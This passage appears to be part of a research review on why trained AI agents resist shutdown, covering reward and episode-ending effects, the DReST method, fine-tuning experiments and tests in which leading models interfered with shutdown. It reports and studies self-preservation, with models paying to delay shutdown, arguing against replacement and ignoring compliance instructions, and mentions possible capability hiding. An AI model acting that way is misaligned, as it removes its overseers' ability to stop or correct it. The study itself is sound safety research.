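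The critique does not affect the mathematics of Turner and colleagues' results, but it undermines using them as the probability that an agent will avoid shutdown. The results still give designers a reason to train agents to accept shutdown, because rewards chosen without considering shutdown may favor resisting it. They do not establish how often such training would fail, which depends on the training methods and data.

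### When survival becomes an end in itself

An agent that values continuing to run only as a means to its goal has no reason to resist shutdown once its work is done. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes one way an agent might come to pursue survival for its own sake.

The problem arises when an agent learns its reward from people's choices between short stretches of behaviour. People often choose a stretch because of what they expect to follow it, so their choices reflect value as well as reward. A common learning method is based on the assumption that the choices depend only on reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the stretches are single steps and the comparisons link all the states, this method can learn the value function plus a constant instead of the reward.

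Even slightly confusing the two can greatly reduce the reward an agent earns. In their example, an agent waits in a common state, passes through a stepping stone with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward and then returns to the common state. Suppose the goal gives 20 and the agent has a 1% chance per step of leaving the common state. The best policy earns about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward for the stepping stone is 1 instead of −1, the agent expects 1 per step from staying there and only 0.21 from continuing to the goal. It therefore stays on the stepping stone and actually loses 1 per step.

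Similarly, in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of going on to get a key. Completing the level would have ended the game, and the agent would have received no more learned reward.

Marklund and colleagues apply the idea to shutdown in a brief thought experiment. If people want an agent to shut down, steps towards shutdown have value, and a confused reward function rewards the agent for taking them. The agent then has a reason to stay on and keep taking them. They describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself, although the agent in the example stays on to collect the reward for these steps.

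A learned reward for operating would be a more direct case. Suppose people prefer clips of a running robot to clips of an idle one because the running robot will soon do something useful. The learned reward function might then reward the robot just for running, a survival bonus that no designer chose. Such a robot would have a reason to resist shutdown even with no work left. It would also be harder to pay off unless people offered running time as payment, because money can buy paperclips for an AI that wants them after it has shut down, but can't replace the experience of running.

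### Language models that end their own answers

When developers train language models with reinforcement learning, an episode is often a single answer or task. The main reward usually comes at the end and is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Thornley and MacAskill note that most of these setups also include adjustments such as length penalties, or rewards for correct formatting or intermediate steps. Their payment method relies on such adjustments, because an AI that can only pass or fail maximises its chance of passing, whatever its attitude to risk. They suggest that trainers could also let the AI bet on its own success.

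The model usually ends the episode itself, by producing a marker that closes its answer. It receives its reward at that point, so training on single answers gives it no general reason to prolong an episode. Continuing is worthwhile only if it improves the answer enough. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the model has a 60% chance of being right if it answers now and a 65% chance if it first writes another 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that make up its output. Without discounting or a length penalty, it should continue. With a penalty of 0.1 for the extra tokens, it should stop. It should also stop if each token is discounted by γ = 0.9999, which reduces the value of the later answer to 0.59.

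A length limit is more like a shutdown because it comes from outside the model. If the trainer gives an unfinished answer a reward of 0, the limit works like a termination, but the model can't postpone it, so it learns to finish in time. If the trainer leaves unfinished answers out of the update, they have no direct effect on what the model learns. The distinction between termination and truncation also works differently in GRPO, which doesn't estimate the value of each intermediate state. There, the score given to an interrupted answer determines whether interruption counts as a loss.

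Long tasks come closer to meeting the four conditions. Suppose an agent spends hours writing software and receives a reward only if the finished program passes its tests. If it complies with a shutdown halfway through, it gets nothing, so any chance of resisting and then finishing is better, as it is for the bird below its threshold.

Training reinforces resistance only if the model meets interruptions that it can get around, but these needn't be shutdown commands. A model that earns reward by restarting crashed programs or extending time-outs might later try to get around a shutdown command too. Whether it does depends on how it generalises, which the reward scheme alone doesn't determine. If this training is the only cause of the model's resistance, that resistance should last only until the task is done.

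Designers could remove the incentive to resist shutdown by rewarding compliance, but too large a reward would encourage the model to provoke a shutdown. Suppose finishing a task earns a reward of 1, and the model has a 30% chance of finishing if it isn't interrupted. If complying with a shutdown earns 0.5, the model does better by provoking one than by working. If complying earns 0.1, it does better by resisting whenever resistance gives it more than a 10% chance of finishing. A reward of 0.3 removes both incentives because it equals the expected reward from continuing uninterrupted. Algorithms that estimate values credit the model with this amount automatically when a shutdown is treated as truncation, provided the estimates are accurate.

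Language models can also learn to defend their own operation without reward. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on example replies that argued against shutdown or replacement, citing losses such as accumulated context and unfinished work. The researchers tested the models in 36 interactive scenarios, in which another AI talked to the model for up to eight turns and a judge scored self-preservation from 1 to 10. In one conversation that scored 8, the model argued clearly for its continued operation without refusing to shut down or deceiving anyone. Because the models learned this behavior from examples, a prediction based only on rewards and episode endings would have missed it.

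## Experiments on shutdown and interruption

The best way to test whether episode endings make an agent avoid interruption is to remove its other reasons for avoiding it. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) did this in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* using Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad.

The agents never received the task's own reward. Each one started with a policy copied from demonstrations by a simulated expert. As training continued, the expert ended the run with an emergency stop whenever the agent chose an action much worse than the best one. The agent normally received a reward of −1 for a stop and 0 for every other step, plus a term that discouraged it from drifting from the copied policy.

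In one set of runs, the researchers removed the −1 reward, which left the agent with no reward-based reason to depart from the copied policy. But the software recorded each stop as a termination, and the agent still learned to avoid stops. It drifted away from the copied policy, and its success rate fell sharply.

Termination must have caused this, because stops carried no penalty. Pronovost and colleagues explain that an agent can't collect the other terms in its objective once a run has ended. Losing them acts like a survival bonus if they are positive on average, and would have the opposite effect if they were negative.

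In their other experiments, the researchers recorded stops as truncations, so the learning target after a stop still included the value of the state the agent had reached.

Suppose continuing is worth 100 and γ = 0.99. The agent then learns that a stop costs it:

| | No penalty for a stop | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop recorded as termination | 99 | 100 |
| Stop recorded as truncation | 0 | 1 |

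If a stop is treated as termination, the designer's penalty makes almost no difference, because the future reward the agent loses is so much larger. Treating the stop as truncation leaves the penalty as the only loss.

### Avoiding stops because of a penalty

With truncation and a penalty of 1, the agent still avoids stops, but now because the penalty lowers its reward. Whether this helps depends on when the expert intervenes. If the expert stops every action that differs from its own, an agent can avoid stops only by copying the expert. If the expert stops only the worst mistakes, many useless policies also avoid stops.

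In one test, the expert intervened only when the spacecraft descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground, while an agent also trained to stay close to the copied policy learned to land.

The difference between the two agents was larger when there was a delay between the mistake and the stop. With immediate stops, the agent that only avoided them landed successfully 62% of the time, and the agent that also stayed close to the copied policy succeeded 99% of the time. With a delay of 32 steps, the rates were 1% and 99%. Both training methods used truncation, so these figures don't measure the harm done by termination.

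Even with truncation, frequent stops leave the agent with less experience to learn from. When the researchers added false stops often enough to interrupt 80% of runs of the usual successful length, the agent trained with the better method still landed 92% of the time. When the stops were frequent enough to interrupt 99% of such runs, its success rate fell to 61%.

The experiments used a simulated expert. The agents could not disable the stop and could avoid it only by flying differently, which is often what a designer wants. When the stopping rule forbade part of the expert's landing style, the agent that stayed close to the copied policy learned to descend more slowly and to circle back for a second attempt. So fewer stops can mean that an agent has become better at its task, has given up on it, or, where it has the means, is resisting being stopped.

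### Interruptions that override an action

An operator can also interrupt an agent by taking control temporarily without ending the episode. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if it didn't learn to avoid such interruptions from experiencing them. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes Orseau and Armstrong's proposal as training agents with a suitable algorithm, such as Q-learning or a modified version of SARSA.

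Q-learning and SARSA differ here in the same way as on the cliff. Suppose a robot can earn 10 points by going through a corridor or 8 by taking a detour. Half the time, an operator turns it back inside the corridor and it earns nothing. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning values entering the corridor at 10, because its target doesn't depend on what the operator makes the robot do. Ordinary SARSA's target includes the effect of the interruptions, so it values the corridor at 5 and the robot learns to take the detour. The modified version of SARSA computes its target using the action the robot would have chosen without the operator.

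Q-learning has this advantage only if the software records the operator's action as an override. If it instead records that the agent tried to continue and the episode ended, Q-learning also values the corridor at 5.

Jan Leike and colleagues tested the idea in 2017 with neural networks in a small grid world. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed the interruption, while A2C learned to resist it. A2C is a policy gradient method, so it adjusts the policy directly according to the returns the agent receives. Both agents faced the same task, so the difference came from the algorithms, not the reward or the way episodes ended. But the two algorithms differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence about the cause than the Lunar Lander runs with no penalty.

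Thornley and colleagues point out that safe interruptibility doesn't work with policy gradient methods, a family that includes the GRPO algorithm used for language models. They add that safe interruptibility only ensures that training never rewards the agent for avoiding shutdown, so the agent could still generalise badly and resist shutdown in deployment.

Truncation faces a related objection. Crediting an agent with the value of continuing is similar to utility indifference, a proposal that adds a correction so that the agent always expects to do equally well whether or not it is shut down. Such an agent acts as if shutdown were impossible. It has no reason to resist, but it also has no reason to keep its off switch working or leave its work in a safe state.

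### A reward for varying the episode length

Thornley and colleagues' own method changes the reward instead of how the software records the end of an episode. They want an agent to do well in an episode of any given length without preferring one length to another. Their reward function, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), gives less reward for a length the more often the agent has already chosen it.

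The agent plays the same small task many times in a row, and the reward for collecting a coin worth c on the i-th run is

λ^(N − (i−1)/k) × c/m

Here N is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most the agent could have collected at that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The researchers used λ = 0.9.

Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long one on all of its first four runs. On the fifth, the multiplier is 0.9² = 0.81 if it chooses the long one again and 0.9⁻² = 1.23 if it switches. If it had chosen each length twice, the multiplier would be 1 whichever it chose next.

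The agent can't alternate between lengths, because all the runs look the same to it and it has no memory of earlier runs, so it can only vary its choice by choosing at random. Over 64 runs, an agent that always collects everything available at its chosen length has an average multiplier of 0.29 if it always picks the longer run, and 1.05 if it picks each length half the time. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises the expected reward chooses evenly between the lengths and does as well as possible at each.

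The DReST experiments used small grids. In the main example, a run ends after four steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds four more. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run and one worth 3 in a long run. Ten agents received the DReST reward during training, and ten received an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins they collected.

Neutrality measures how evenly an agent chooses between lengths, using the entropy of its choices. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 when the agent chooses each equally often and 0 when it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available at the length it chose.

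| | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| DReST | 0.9945 | 0.900 |

A neutrality of 0.199 corresponds to choosing one length about 97% of the time, and a neutrality of 0.9945 corresponds to a split of about 54 to 46. The agents trained with the ordinary reward nearly always pressed the button.

Both groups of agents had the same grid, learning algorithm and episode endings, so the reward caused the difference in their behavior. The ordinary agents pressed the button because a longer episode let them reach a better coin. No operator was trying to stop them, so the test measures a preference for longer episodes rather than resistance to being stopped.

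The usefulness score leaves out the performance loss Thorstad objects to, because it compares what an agent collects only with the most it could have collected at the episode length it chose. Here, choosing each length half the time lowers the most an agent can collect on average from 3 to 2.5.

In complicated tasks, designers may not know the maximum m for each length. To see how much this matters, the researchers removed the division by m and varied the value of one coin from a hundredth to a hundred times that of the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. But a score of 0.5 corresponds to choosing one length 89% of the time, so the agent could still strongly favor one length.

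### From random choices to accepting shutdown

Thornley and colleagues expect that an agent that chooses randomly between a short run and a long one will not resist shutdown, although its random choices might suggest that it would resist half the time. Resisting usually means giving something up. An agent that turns down chances to change its shutdown time when it would lose nothing by taking them would be acting oddly if it then gave something up to make such a change. They compare such an agent to a person who decides something by tossing a coin and then pays to have the coin biased. Their argument assumes that a capable agent would avoid this kind of inconsistency.

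In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether DReST training carries over to new situations. They first trained neural networks in many different grids and tested them in new ones. Agents trained with DReST had neutrality scores of about 0.75 with the PPO algorithm and 0.77 with A2C, compared with 0 for agents trained with an ordinary reward.

The DReST agents were also more useful in the new grids, scoring 0.74 with both algorithms, while the ordinary agents scored 0.67 and 0.64. The ordinary agents had done better in the training grids. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting to them.

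They then fine-tuned four open language models on written choices. In a typical question, each option paired shutdown after 50,000 or 100,000 steps with a stronger or weaker piece of work. After DReST training, the models nearly always chose the stronger work but varied the shutdown time. Their neutrality scores on new tasks were between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 for models fine-tuned with an ordinary reward.

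The more informative test let the models make a later shutdown more likely by accepting lower scores for their work. In one question, a model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can spend time writing a script that reduces the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but its work would then score 1 if shutdown is early and 7 if it is late. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, even though it lowers the score at either shutdown time. A model that maximises its expected score writes the script, and a neutral one does not.

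An October 2026 update to *Towards shutdownable agents* gives the share of answers in which the models paid to influence shutdown. The researchers had found that the order of the options partly explained some of their earlier results, so they repeated the language-model experiments with larger models and randomised the order. The last two columns are for a follow-up test in which paying raised the expected score by at most 0.6 points:

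| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary reward | DReST | Ordinary reward, small gain | DReST, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 80.5% | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.7% | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 81.4% | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The two fine-tuned versions of each model differed only in their reward, so the reward caused the reduction. But DReST training did not make the models fully neutral. On the main test, every model still paid to influence shutdown in about two thirds of its answers or more.

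More random answers don't fully explain the fall. Randomness alone would move the shares towards 50%, but two models fell below 50% when the gain was small. The DReST models also still chose sensibly on other questions. They nearly always took an action that improved their work at one shutdown time without making it worse at the other, and they rarely took one that lowered both their expected score and the quality of the work.

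The experiment doesn't explain why the models chose to pay so often. They already paid in at least 80% of answers before this fine-tuning, and fine-tuning with the ordinary reward changed that share by less than 7 percentage points. The questions give scores and probabilities, and paying always raises the expected score, so a model could choose to pay by doing the arithmetic. No model had to accept or resist an actual shutdown.

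### Shutdown answers and human feedback

Training on human feedback may also make language models resist shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) describes questionnaires from 2023 in which Ethan Perez and colleagues found that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback.

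This suggests that the feedback training was a cause, since the comparison was between different amounts of it. The result isn't evidence that termination was a cause, because training on single answers gives a model no general reason to prolong an episode. Human raters might have preferred answers with a confident or helpful personality, and a wish to keep operating might have come with that personality. The questionnaires also measured what models stated, not what they did.

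### Tests of self-preservation in leading models

In several experiments, leading language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, usually while they had a task or goal to complete. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of properties that could make AI systems hard to control, and two of the studies are relevant to self-preservation.

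Three reviewers independently judged whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, covered all its important parts and was likely to apply outside the laboratory. Both self-preservation studies got the middle rating, "proceed with caution", on all three questions. The review therefore rates the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely the behaviour is.

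Shutdown avoidance is hard to interpret because a model may just be trying to finish its task. Thorstad discusses a study of 13 models in which the three most capable often avoided shutdown. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the avoidance rate to 2% or less in OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when it was also told to comply even if it couldn't finish the task, but fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

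A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by making the request even clearer. Either explaining how to allow the shutdown or giving the reason for it was enough, even when the reason was that a more capable system would replace the model. A model that valued its own survival would have had more reason to resist after learning that it would be replaced. The results therefore fit a conflict between instructions better than a desire to survive, at least for those models in that task.

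A model may also be imitating the human writing it was trained on, which includes stories about machines that resist being shut down. A dramatic scenario could prompt it to continue in the same way. Uuk and colleagues conclude that neither study rules out role-playing or simple instruction-following. In one of the studies, the models were much less likely to act to protect their values when the researchers removed explicit information about the plan to change those values.

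The design of a scenario can also push a model towards resistance. In the other study, a harmful action was the only way for the model to preserve its goal. A model looking for a solution will therefore find the harmful one, whether or not it cares about continuing to operate. Some models justified their actions by citing their own value to the organisation they worked for, which suggests they were treating survival as a means to another goal.

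The reason an agent resists shutdown matters less to someone who has to shut it down, because the agent resists whether it is playing a part or misunderstood which instruction took priority. But knowing the reason helps predict when resistance will occur and what will remove it. For example, a clearer instruction can resolve a misunderstanding but might not work on an agent that has learned to treat interruptions as lost reward.

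Neither study can show whether reward or termination in training produced the behaviour, because neither varied how training treated interruptions. To find out, researchers would need to train two copies of one model on the same long tasks, scoring interrupted attempts as failures for one copy and crediting them with their expected value for the other. They could then compare how the copies respond to a shutdown request that neither saw in training.

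Under stricter scoring, the review's rating of the evidence for self-preservation also drops to "speculative", while more generous scoring leaves it unchanged. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favored striking positive results, and the models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier. Both self-preservation studies tested only reactions to an immediate threat. They did not test whether agents protect themselves more quietly, by hiding what they can do or gathering resources long before anyone tries to shut them down.
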